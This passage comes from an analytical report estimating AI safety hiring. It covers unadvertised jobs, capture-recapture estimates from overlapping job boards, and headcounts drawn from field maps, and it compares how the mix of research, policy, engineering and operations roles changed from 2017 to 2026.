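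An analyst can also test whether the model relies on titles by changing "research engineer" to "member of technical staff" in some of the test postings and leaving the duties alone. If the model often changes its answer, it isn't following the rule. The model should work from the full posting. 80,000 Hours uses language models to summarize job descriptions as bullet points, and a summary may leave out duties or change their order, which would affect the tie-break.

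Finally, the analyst should use the same model and instructions for every year. An analyst who switches to a newer model partway through should also use it to recode the older postings, or the switch will create another break like the one in June 2024.

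## Estimating jobs that are never advertised

A count of postings misses jobs that employers fill without advertising. Careers advisers often say that 80% of jobs are never advertised, which would mean 500 jobs in total for every 100 advertised. According to UCF's *Is it true that 80% of job openings are not advertised?* (2024), a university careers page, the figure probably comes from anecdotes and informal surveys. Careers books helped to popularize it as a way to encourage networking.

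Research on whole economies gives lower figures. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites a rough estimate that American employers advertised 60% to 70% of vacancies online in 2014. At that rate, 100 online vacancies would imply 143 to 167 in all. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009) estimates that more than one in six American hires happen without a vacancy. The government survey behind that figure counts word-of-mouth recruiting as a vacancy, so the share of hires made without an advertisement is probably higher.

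There seems to be no figure for unadvertised jobs in AI safety, and using one from elsewhere is risky. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, found in a survey of employers that recruiting through networks is especially important in professional services but less common at smaller firms. Most AI safety nonprofits are small and do professional work, so they could rely on networks more or less than the average employer.

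### Ways to fill a job without a posting

Some of the routes below add people to the field without adding openings, because nobody is trying to fill an existing position from outside.

| Route | Jobs most affected | Is there an opening? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed round, in which the employer invites selected people to apply | Senior posts in every role family | Yes |
| Referral, with no advertisement | Operations jobs that need knowledge of the field, and research | Yes |
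| Permanent job for a former fellow | Junior research and research engineering | Yes, unless the fellow was already an employee |
| Internal move | Engineering at AI companies, and management | No |
| Role created for a particular person | Senior research and leadership | Usually not, because no position existed beforehand |
| Founding an organization | Leadership | No |

The best evidence on internal moves comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that AI companies fill safety implementation roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. These roles turn research ideas into working parts of a product. When an engineer moves to a safety team, the company may advertise the old job as ordinary software engineering. A count of safety postings would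 then miss both the move and the replacement.

The interviews also suggest that referrals matter because organizations have few senior people to supervise new staff, so they want candidates who need little help. They learn more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague's strong recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or publications. But an employer can advertise a job and still choose someone it knows. Perry, in *The Rise of AI in Job Postings*, an analysis for the hiring-software company Ashby, found that technical jobs with "AI" in the title were less likely than other technical jobs to go to people who applied or came through referrals. Recruiters more often approached the person directly or used an agency. These were AI jobs in general, and all of them had postings.

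In operations, the importance of connections probably varies with the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but often need insiders for programme and talent management. It describes personal connections as the most promising way into the field for generalists, because fellowships mostly select for research skills. But it also mentions anecdotal reports that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, so employers clearly advertise some of these jobs.

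Fellowships may account for many unadvertised research jobs. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. If 150 had finished, more than 50 would have been hired. In a notice for economics and policy fellows, Anthropic says 25% to 50% of past fellows received an offer. It doesn't say how many of the fellows it hired had applied through an ordinary posting, so adding all 50 to a count of advertised jobs could count some jobs twice.

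New organizations also create jobs that were never openings. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that about 10% of MATS fellows from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organization, and it includes a guess that the field gains a number of organizations "in the low tens" each year. Twenty new organizations with two founders each would add 40 such jobs. Existing organizations may also fill an opening without an outside hire, for example when one can't find a new leader and a researcher there takes over.

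Evidence on closed rounds for senior jobs is thinner. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience. It thinks its job board may understate this demand because employers may not often advertise such jobs. That is plausible, but an employer who would love to hire such people doesn't necessarily have a position to fill. MATS Research heard of large organizations that wanted more staff and had the capacity to grow, but had no openings because of internal limits on headcount.

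None of this shows what share of jobs go unadvertised. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are an important route into jobs, though Anthropic's figures support that finding.

### Candidate searches and board placements

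Besides running its job board, 80,000 Hours gives hiring managers tailored lists of promising candidates. The results of the two services might seem to allow a comparison of hidden and advertised hiring. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 candidate searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search had made a difference. It also knows of 142 people who landed opportunities in 2024 they had found on the board.

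The figures don't support an estimate that about 14% of hires (24 of 166) came through the hidden market. The searches cover about two and a half years and the board placements only one. The 142 placements can include people who would have found the job anyway, while the 24 leave out hires that the search didn't affect. A manager who asks for names may also have advertised the job, perhaps on the same board.

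The search figures show that many employers look for candidates directly, since 491 searches is about 200 a year, but they can't show whether the practice is becoming more common. An earlier version of the service closed in January 2021, and 80,000 Hours didn't restart it until 2023. It has since used language models to cut the human work in a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, so a later rise in searches could simply mean that each one took less work.

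The board placements are also a poor guide to how many advertised jobs employers fill. The 142 known placements equal 2.6% of the 5,498 vacancies that the board published in 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, which would be 7.7%. The other vacancies may have been filled by people who found them elsewhere, or may have stayed unfilled.

### Estimating from two overlapping lists

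Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish in one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For job postings, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ postings and share m of them, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one board lists 100 AI safety postings, another lists 80, and 50 appear on both. The second board lists half of the first board's postings. If it also lists half of all postings, the total is 160. The two boards together list 130 different postings, so about 30 would be on neither.

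The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Appearing on one board doesn't change a posting's chance of appearing on the other.
- Every posting has the same chance of appearing on a given board.
- The lists cover the same jobs on the same date.
- The analyst has matched the records correctly and removed anything that isn't a job.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the estimate can be off by chance. The usual approximation for its standard error is √[n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ m³], which is about 10 here, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 140 to 180. Violating the assumptions can cause larger errors. The table below uses invented numbers, and the true number of postings in each row is 160.

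| Situation | First board | Second board | Shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 100 | 80 | 50 | 160 |
| The second board copies 20 more postings from the first | 100 | 100 | 70 | 143 |
| The boards specialize in different jobs | 100 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| The analyst fails to match 10 shared postings | 100 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

Copied listings are a serious problem with boards such as the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Even two boards that don't copy listings may both cover Anthropic and METR but miss the same new nonprofit. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low.

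Comparing a board with employer feeds avoids the problem of boards copying from each other. An analyst can check what share of the postings in the feeds reached the board. Some will be missing because the board's staff rejected them, and these shouldn't count as postings the staff failed to find. The analyst also has to assume that the board finds jobs equally well at employers without feeds, which is doubtful because those employers are often small.

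The most important limitation of capture-recapture is that it estimates only the advertised jobs that both lists missed, because a job that nobody advertised could not appear on either list. In the example, the estimate would be 160 whether employers had filled 10 or 500 other jobs privately.

### The method in official statistics

Beręsewicz and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate how many Polish employers had at least one vacancy. They compared a public register of jobs reported to employment offices with Pracuj.pl, a commercial job board. For the end of March 2018, they found 12,118 employers on the register and 8,055 on the board, with only 634 on both. The simple capture-recapture formula gives 153,960 employers with vacancies, nearly three times the official survey's estimate of 54,655.

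The estimate was too high because the two lists attract different employers. Pracuj.pl charges for advertisements and attracts employers looking for skilled professionals, while employment offices receive more low-paid jobs. Only 1.1% of the small and medium-sized employers on the employment offices' register also used Pracuj.pl, compared with 17% of the large ones. Applying the formula to each size group separately didn't help, as it gave 336,690 for small and medium-sized employers alone.

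The researchers then built a model that allows for lists with little overlap, and used it to estimate that there were 73,536 employers in the first quarter of 2018. Across the four quarters of that year, the survey's estimates were 10% to 26% below the model's. Beręsewicz and colleagues conclude that the survey misses some employers, partly because many don't respond.

The model's estimates may also be wrong, because the model assumes that the register is equally likely to include large and smaller employers. The survey's totals suggest that the register included about 43% of large employers with vacancies and 19% of the rest. These totals may be wrong, but the researchers' simulations show that the model becomes more biased as the difference between the two shares grows.

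*Study on inferring job vacancies from online job advertisements* (Suffian, 2024), which looks at European data as a whole, reports promising results for some countries and industries. However, it describes the data as still experimental and not usable for estimating the total number of vacancies.

### Asking employers about each hire

The most direct way to find unadvertised jobs is to ask employers how they made each recent hire. IAB, a labour-market research institute, asks employers in Germany which of their search methods led to a hire. Personal contacts and staff recommendations accounted for nearly 30% of new hires in 2015, more than any other method (IAB, 2016). Some of these hires may have been for jobs that were also advertised, so this figure isn't the share of jobs that went unadvertised.

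A survey of AI safety employers should ask separately how the employer found each person it hired and whether it advertised the job. It should also ask whether the person was already an employee or fellow, and whether the position existed before the employer had that person in mind. Asking about every hire in the past year would be better than asking for an estimated percentage, since employers may remember a difficult public search more clearly than a quick private one.

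Small employers may be the hardest to reach. In the Polish survey, about 35% of firms with up to nine staff responded, compared with 94% of those with at least 50. If AI safety employers responded at similar rates, an unweighted average would mostly reflect the larger organizations.

### Comparing new staff with past postings

If employers won't answer, an analyst can look for new people on their team pages and check whether a posting preceded each appointment. This takes an archive of postings and two copies of each team page, perhaps a year apart:

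1. List everyone who appears only on the later page, and use public profiles to find their start dates and previous jobs.
2. Set aside founders, contractors, current fellows and people who moved from another part of the same organization.
3. For each remaining person, look for a posting from the same employer for similar work that was live in the 12 months before they started.
4. Match each posting to one person, unless the advertisement makes clear that the employer wanted several.
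5. Label each hire "advertised", "no posting found" or "unclear", and have someone else check a sample.

Twelve months is a generous window. *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth* (Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) matched Danish job advertisements to employment records and found that two-thirds of the extra hiring associated with an advertisement happened in the same quarter and the rest in the next. AI safety research posts may take longer to fill, especially at universities, but a longer window increases the risk of matching a person to an advertisement for somebody else's job. The analyst should repeat the comparison with a six-month window to see how much the result changes.

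Suppose the team pages show 50 new people, ten of whom are founders, contractors, fellows or internal transfers. Of the other 40, 26 match a posting and 14 don't, so the apparent unadvertised share is 35%. If the archive contains only 90% of the employers' postings, the 26 matches imply about 29 advertised hires, and the share falls to 28%. If instead the archive is complete but two of the 26 matches are coincidences, the share rises to 40%.

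In the Danish study, about 21% of hires were at firms with no matched advertisement at any time between 2003 and mid-2009. Bagger and colleagues had to discard about a third of the advertisements because they lacked a company number, so some of the firms with no match must have advertised. The 21% also leaves out unadvertised hires at firms that did advertise other jobs. Given both problems, it could be above or below the true share of unadvertised hires.

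Public profiles introduce errors too. People are much less likely to list less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn, according to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which checked more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships by hand. A former fellow may therefore look like an ordinary outside hire. Team pages also miss anyone who joined and left between the two copies, and some organizations don't name all their staff. The method is least useful for large AI companies, which don't publish complete staff lists and, according to the MATS interviews, fill many safety roles internally.

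The unadvertised share of hires also can't be applied directly to the number of openings on a given day. An employer that already has someone in mind may fill a job within a week, while an advertised job may stay open for months. If the 26 advertised jobs in the example were each open for nine weeks and the 14 unadvertised ones for one week, the unadvertised jobs would make up 35% of the year's hires but less than 6% of the openings on an average day.

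## Checking the count against headcounts and field maps

An employer that fills the jobs it advertises gains staff, unless people leave as fast as others join. A headcount can therefore show whether a count of postings is plausible. For AI safety, headcounts come from staff estimates in field maps.

### From a list of organizations to a headcount

The most detailed field map is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese found organizations through Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. McAleese recorded each organization's founding year and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, using its team page, LinkedIn and its recent research. The final figures are informed guesses, not numbers supplied by employers.

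At the large AI companies, McAleese tried to count only the teams that work full-time on safety, and got 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. METR, which works only on safety, has 31. The 2025 totals are the sum across all the organizations. McAleese made a similar count in 2022.

| Year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 300 | about 100 | about 400 | 75% |
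| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 | 55% |

Technical work includes interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities, while non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese mostly sorted organizations and teams rather than individual jobs, so any operations staff among METR's 31 FTEs count as technical. The split therefore can't be converted into the four role families.

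McAleese compiled the newer list in September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 400 people were working directly on the risk of an AI-related catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. That agreement is limited evidence, because 80,000 Hours combined three methods, one of which used McAleese's figures, and the methods gave average estimates for technical staff of 196, 267 and 580.

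### Growth in staff and growth in the list

Before rounding, McAleese's 2022 list contained 363 FTEs and the 2025 list contained 1,093. (The summary of the 2025 post gives 500 non-technical FTEs, but the organizations in its table add up to 489.) Matching the two lists by name shows where the additional FTEs came from.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs in the 2022 list | 277 | 86 |
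| Net change at organizations named in 2022 | +26 | +90 |
| Organizations and teams that started after 2022 | +238 | +195 |
| Older organizations missing from the 2022 list | +143 | +128 |
| Independent researchers and others not at a named organization in 2022 | −80 | −10 |
| **FTEs in the 2025 list** | **604** | **489** |

The older organizations McAleese added in 2025 include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, all of which existed by 2018. Together these additions have 271 FTEs. Many of those people were probably already in their jobs in 2022, but comparing the totals would count them all as growth.

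If all 271 were, the field grew by 549 FTEs in three years, assuming the number of independent researchers stayed the same. If none were, it grew by 820. That is 183 to 273 FTEs a year, and the rounded totals give 233, close to the middle of the range. So the headline growth figure is reasonable, although the wider list raises it and the missing independent researchers lower it.

The wider list also changes the measured split between technical and non-technical staff. If the 2022 count included the older organizations at their 2025 size, its technical share would fall from 76% to 66%. The share in 2025 was 55%, so up to half of the apparent shift towards non-technical work could come from McAleese finding more organizations.

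Non-technical work did grow, though. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI rules, opened in 2024 and accounts for 50 of the new FTEs. McAleese also found more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance" in 2025, up from 45 in 2022. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so some of that increase could be existing researchers adopting a popular label.

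### Estimating earlier years

McAleese fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and reports that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. But the list gives each organization's staff size only for 2025, so McAleese assumed that every organization had been that size since it was founded.

The series counts each organization at full size from its founding year, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010. Five organizations listed as founded in 2016, including OpenAI, raise the technical total from 56 to 108 that year. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high.

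Overestimating staff numbers in the early years makes growth since then look too slow. McAleese's 2022 post assumed instead that staff numbers rose steadily from the founding year. Applying each method to the 2025 list gives very different results for 2022.

| Basis for the 2022 figure | Technical FTEs in 2022 | Implied annual growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every organization already at its 2025 size | 386 | 16% |
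| McAleese's count at the time | 277 | 30% |
| Steady growth from one person at founding | about 158 | 56% |

Assuming that every organization started with one person goes too far in the other direction. Under that assumption, Conjecture and FAR, two research groups founded in 2022, had one person each that year, but McAleese had counted ten at each. McAleese also points out that some organizations grow quickly and then level off, which neither assumption allows for. The count made at the time is the best of the three, though the 30% includes some growth in the list. Field map maintainers should keep a dated copy of the staff estimates each year so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

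The 2022 post also included a forecast, which turned out to be too low. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. McAleese first found 620, then reduced this to 604 after a reader noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. The corrected table has one entry with 30. (Its bottom row still shows the old total of 645, which includes organizations that have closed. The entries now add up to 629.)

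Most of the forecast's error came from a starting figure that was too low. McAleese's model had staff growing by 28% a year, so a forecast of 484 implies about 230 people in 2022, well below the 277 in the count. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given 581, within 4% of the number found. That close match is partly due to the change in the list, so it is weak evidence that the growth rate was right.

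### Corrections from readers and employers

Readers who worked at the organizations, or knew them well, corrected several of McAleese's figures. The list gives 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, but a reader from the centre put its technical safety staff at about 18. It gives 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a reader from that centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, so the relevant number may be about six. McAleese offered to lower the listed figure.

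The reader from Berkeley also argued that the list counts people at AI safety organizations rather than people who do AI safety work. Many academics do safety research without belonging to a group that uses the label. The reader added that the list leaves out many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety. McAleese agreed that the method misses people who split their time between safety and other research. It could also miss people who work on safety full-time at organizations known for something else.

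Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years and suggested that the current list might also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the new post covered more organizations and used a different method for earlier years. For 2022, the longer list has the larger effect, adding 143 technical FTEs, while using 2025 staff numbers for organizations already on the old list adds fewer than 50. Since the old list missed so many organizations that existed in 2022, it is reasonable to suspect that the current one is missing some too.

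Official figures suggest that the list undercounts the UK's AI Security Institute. McAleese gives it 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, but the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Around February 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the institute's total staff at over 150.

The right number for the EU's AI Office depends on which staff are included. Voss put its staff at about 85, with only around 30 working specifically on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McAleese's figure of 50 is close to the size of that unit, but McAleese classes all 50 as non-technical, while most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

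AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety staff, and outside estimates vary widely. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working to make the technology safe, reportedly about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese lists about 110 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined, with 25 at OpenAI. The two estimates may define safety work differently. A company's safety staff could include people who remove abusive users or write content rules, while McAleese looked for teams doing research or governance.

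### From headcount to hires

To compare these headcounts with job listings, we need to estimate how many people employers hired. If an organization starts the year with 100 staff, loses 20 and ends with 130, it must have hired 50. In general:

hires = growth in headcount + number of people who left

McAleese's totals rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 233 a year. The average headcount over the period was about 750. If 15% of staff left each year, employers also had to hire about 113 replacements a year, for a total of about 345 hires a year.

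The 15% leaving rate is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published one for AI safety. It should include people who move between safety organizations. When a researcher leaves Apollo Research for METR, the field's headcount doesn't change, but METR has made a hire and Apollo may need to make one too.

Staff losses at an employer in a related field give some idea of the upper end for turnover. CyberScoop reported that an information technology laboratory at NIST, the US standards agency, had 289 staff after losing about 89 in a year. If it hired nobody that year, it started with about 378 and lost about 24% of them. The government was cutting staff across agencies at the time, so most AI safety employers probably lose a smaller share in a normal year.

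| Leaving rate | Replacements a year | Total hires a year | 80,000 Hours AI listings in 2024 per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 233 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 75 | 308 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 113 | 346 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 188 | 421 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 225 | 458 | 2.8 |

The right-hand column uses the roughly 1,260 AI jobs that 80,000 Hours listed in 2024. Averaging the hires over three years barely changes the comparison. If the headcount grew by the same percentage every year and the leaving rate was 15%, the estimate for 2024 alone would be about 353 hires.

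Uncertainty about growth matters more. Growth of 183 to 273 a year, with 10% to 30% of staff leaving each year, implies about 260 to 500 hires. Even 500 is well under half the number of listings. Replacing leavers would explain the whole difference only if 137% of staff left every year, meaning the average job changed hands more than once a year.

Employers also made some of these hires without advertising, so fewer than 346 a year came from advertised openings, which makes the gap larger.

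### Why listings outnumber hires

Most of the gap probably comes from the board covering more kinds of work and more employers than the field map. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found postings from 540 organizations in the board's records for 2023 to 2026, while McAleese's lists include fewer than 120. The board also lists jobs that mainly build skills for later work on AI risk, and McAleese's headcount may not include the people who take them.

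Security jobs are the clearest example. Of the file's 645 postings from AI companies, 314 have an information security tag. McAleese's figures for these companies are meant to cover safety research and governance, not the engineers who protect the companies' computers.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference in coverage could matter. Excluding the 314 security jobs at AI companies, the file has 331 postings from those companies, 215 from the AI Security Institute and 440 from the 53 nonprofits that the analyst identified. These 986 postings are 27% of the file. If the proportion was the same in 2024, about 340 of that year's 1,260 listings came from the kinds of employer and work that McAleese counts.

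That is almost exactly the estimated number of hires, but the match is partly luck. The 340 leaves out safety start-ups such as Goodfire and university research groups, which the field map includes. The 340 also includes some jobs at nonprofits that McAleese may not count. Still, the calculation suggests that a difference in coverage could explain most of the gap, even if employers did not leave hundreds of jobs unfilled.

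Checking the AI Security Institute alone avoids differences in which employers each source covers. It began in 2023, so nearly all its staff joined during the three years the file covers. Dividing its 215 postings by McAleese's figure of 75 FTEs gives 2.9 postings per FTE, not far below the ratio of 3.6 for the whole field. Dividing by the 150 staff that Voss reported gives 1.4. The number of postings per hire is probably lower still, because the institute reported further growth during 2025 and some hires will have left.

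Undercounted staff could explain most of the apparent excess of postings at this employer. Some civil servants may have transferred from other departments into jobs that were never listed on the board, which would somewhat raise the number of postings per advertised hire. The institute could also have filled several positions from one posting, which would hide any unfilled jobs.

If the true totals were 50% higher than McAleese's in both 2022 and 2025, the estimate would rise from 346 to about 520 hires a year. If they were twice as high, it would rise to about 690, and the ratio would fall to 1.8 listings per hire. Support staff may account for part of any shortfall. McAleese's 2022 count was of researchers, broadly defined to include research engineers and analysts, while the 80,000 Hours job board lists many operations posts. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 people worked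 in roles that complemented the 400 working directly on AI risk, though it was highly uncertain about the 800 figure.

Unfilled jobs also contribute to the mismatch between openings and headcounts. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The official figure for 2026 was just over 140. Either the office filled fewer than half of the 35 posts or it lost people while it was hiring, and job postings alone wouldn't show which.

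The other explanations probably have smaller effects. Standing invitations to apply probably make up fewer than 40 of the 1,260 listings. There is no published rate for reposts, but even if one listing in five repeated an earlier one, removing the repeats would leave about 1,000. Fellowships add listings for positions that McAleese may not count as staff, but a programme that accepts dozens of people usually needs only one listing.

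### Why live postings are a poor check on headcount

The number of jobs open on a given day is a much weaker guide to an employer's size than a year's hiring. A fast-growing start-up can have more openings than a much larger institute that has finished expanding. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute listed no open technical roles on its careers page, although it had more than 100 technical staff. Two teams at the US government's AI testing centre were not hiring either, according to a page that NIST (2026) last updated in September. Goodfire had 24 live postings in June 2026, when the latest available estimate of its staff was 29.

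We can still use the estimate of hires to predict how many openings the field should have at once. If each of the 346 hires a year came from a posting that stayed up for nine weeks, about 60 postings would be live on an average day. The eight organizations in AIS Hiring Snapshot alone had 69 in June 2026. Unless most of those postings had been up for much longer than nine weeks, the field was hiring faster in 2026 than McAleese's figures for 2022 to 2025 imply.

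## How the mix of roles changed from 2019 to 2026

The evidence is too patchy to show how the mix of research, engineering, policy and operations jobs changed from 2019 to 2026. Percentages exist only for the AI postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026, and the published totals combine all three years. For earlier years, there are surveys of what employers said they needed and a few examples of jobs.

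| Period | Evidence on the mix | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | Surveys of leaders at effective altruism organizations | A ranking of the skills they wanted, but no shares of jobs |
| 2020 to 2022 | No published count by role | Guesses only |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Charts of the board's skill tags | The direction of change on one board |
| March 2023 to March 2026 | Totals for each skill tag | Shares for the whole period, but no trend |
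| 2024 to 2026 | Interviews with employers and surveys | Which people employers struggle to find |

### What leaders said they needed, 2017 to 2019

Several early AI safety organizations had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Surveys in 2017, 2018 and 2019 asked leaders and experienced staff which skills their own organization needed more of, and which the whole movement needed. The table shows how many people chose each skill in the first two surveys, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), both by 80,000 Hours.

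| Skill | Own organization, 2017 | Own organization, 2018 | Whole movement, 2017 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist research | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 |
| Software development | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Across both questions, mentions of operations rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) repeated the survey with 33 people in 2019. After adjusting for the different samples, it found 16 fewer mentions of operations, or about 25.

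The need may really have risen and fallen that fast. But in March 2018, three months before most people took the second survey, 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. Some respondents had probably read it, which may have influenced their answers.

CEA suggests that the movement had begun to close the gap in operations staff by 2019, but notes that more people saw a need for them in their own organization than in the movement as a whole. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a critical essay that ranks the survey answers, puts operations second among organizations' own needs that year and outside the top seven for the movement. Leaders apparently thought the shortage had eased more at other organizations than at their own.

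By contrast, in both 2017 and 2018, 23 people said the movement needed more experts on government and policy, but only six or seven said their own organization did. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the 23 wanted people to join governments, work on policy at organizations outside the movement, or start new organizations. None of these would be an opening at a respondent's own organization, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many policy staff these employers wanted to hire.

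Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at AI organizations, one each at AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. The 2019 list names only two, from DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others worked partly on AI, for example at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but many worked on charity evaluation, animal welfare or building the movement. A survey with so few people from AI companies will miss most of the demand for engineers.

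A skill could score low even while organizations were hiring for it. 80,000 Hours suspected that skills such as software development scored low mainly because so many people in the movement already had them, so an organization could have been hiring several programmers without listing programming as a need.

High scores are just as hard to interpret. Generalist research ranked at or near the top of organizations' own needs every year, but *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, received more than 100 strong applications for five such positions in 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation received 66 applications in two weeks for two jobs, one in research and one in operations. A commenter on the essay adds that calling something a shortage means little without specifying the salary, because better pay could attract researchers from other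 fields.

### Example jobs and an archived copy of the board

The 80,000 Hours board was already running in these years, but the surviving updates describe only a few jobs each. In February 2019, 80,000 Hours highlighted five jobs at organizations working on AI or on threats to humanity's survival: two for project managers and one each for a recruiter who would also run events, an executive assistant and a research software engineer. Four of the five look like operations jobs, and none is a research post. Such highlights are a poor guide to the board's other listings, so these five jobs are very weak evidence about the field in 2019.

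Totals for the whole board would not fill the gap before 2023, even if someone recovered them. An archived copy of the 80,000 Hours board from 27 June 2024 gives the number of live roles with each skill tag, across all causes. The copy shows no year, but it advertises internships for spring 2025, which suggests 2024. The table compares these counts with the AI postings in the file of 3,654.

| Tag | All causes, live on 27 June 2024 | AI postings, March 2023 to March 2026 |
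|---|---|---|
| Research | 42% | 43% |
| Policy | 31% | 24% |
| Operations | 29% | 19% |
| Software engineering | 12% | 21% |
| Information security | 10% | 19% |

Research has almost the same share in both columns, but the two engineering tags are about twice as common among the AI postings. Using the whole board to estimate the AI mix in 2020 would probably greatly understate engineering's share. The difference in operations is less informative because the archived copy has no strategy tag and still counts strategy jobs as operations, while most of the AI postings date from after the two tags were split.

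The same copy shows 264 live AI roles. At 105 new AI postings a month, about 220 would be live if each listing stayed up for nine weeks, so a total of 264 would mean that listings stayed up for about 11 weeks.

### The rise in policy postings after mid-2023

The only published series that breaks down openings by skill comes from 80,000 Hours, whose charts cover its AI postings from 2023 to early 2025. Research was the most common category throughout. Policy rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, while roles requiring outreach skills were less common than those in the other popular categories.

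The number of policy postings could increase even if policy's share stayed the same, because the total was growing too. AI postings grew from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024. If policy had made up a constant 24% of them, policy postings would have risen from about 15 a month to about 25.

Part of the increase must have come from new employers. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 and had 84 postings with a policy tag by March 2026. The board's staff could not have overlooked those jobs in earlier years, because the institute did not exist. Government jobs and company jobs each briefly outnumbered nonprofit jobs on the board in early 2024.

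The board's priorities may also have contributed. 80,000 Hours notes that the rise coincided with an update to its career rankings, which put AI governance and policy first. Staff might then have searched harder for policy jobs at think tanks they had previously ignored, or accepted more doubtful ones. But the timing alone is weak evidence of this, because governments' growing interest in AI could have both created new jobs and persuaded 80,000 Hours to rank policy careers higher, without any change in how staff chose jobs.

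We can't tell from the published totals how much each explanation contributed. Public institutions account for 212 of the 890 policy postings in the three-year file, but another 406 came from employers that the analyst did not sort by type, many of which could be think tanks. Someone with the dated records could separately count policy postings at employers the board already covered in early 2023 and at employers founded since then. An increase in either group could not come from the staff discovering older employers, though it could still come from the staff becoming less selective.

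### Three years of postings by type of employer

The analyst sorted 1,700 of the 3,654 postings into four employer groups. "AI companies" here means Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A posting can have several tags, so the rows don't add up to 100%. A dash means no published figure.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
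| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 14.0% | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 29.8% | – | – |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48.2% | 54.9% | 23.6% | – |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 22.3% | – | 19.7% |
| All four groups | 1,700 | 48.6% | 28.5% | – | – |
| Employers not sorted | 1,954 | 38.1% | 20.8% | – | – |

The last row is the whole file minus the four groups. Research is about ten percentage points less common in that row, so the four groups are not a fair sample of the rest. The analyst's simple rules left out many small companies, which may want fewer researchers than universities and public institutions do.

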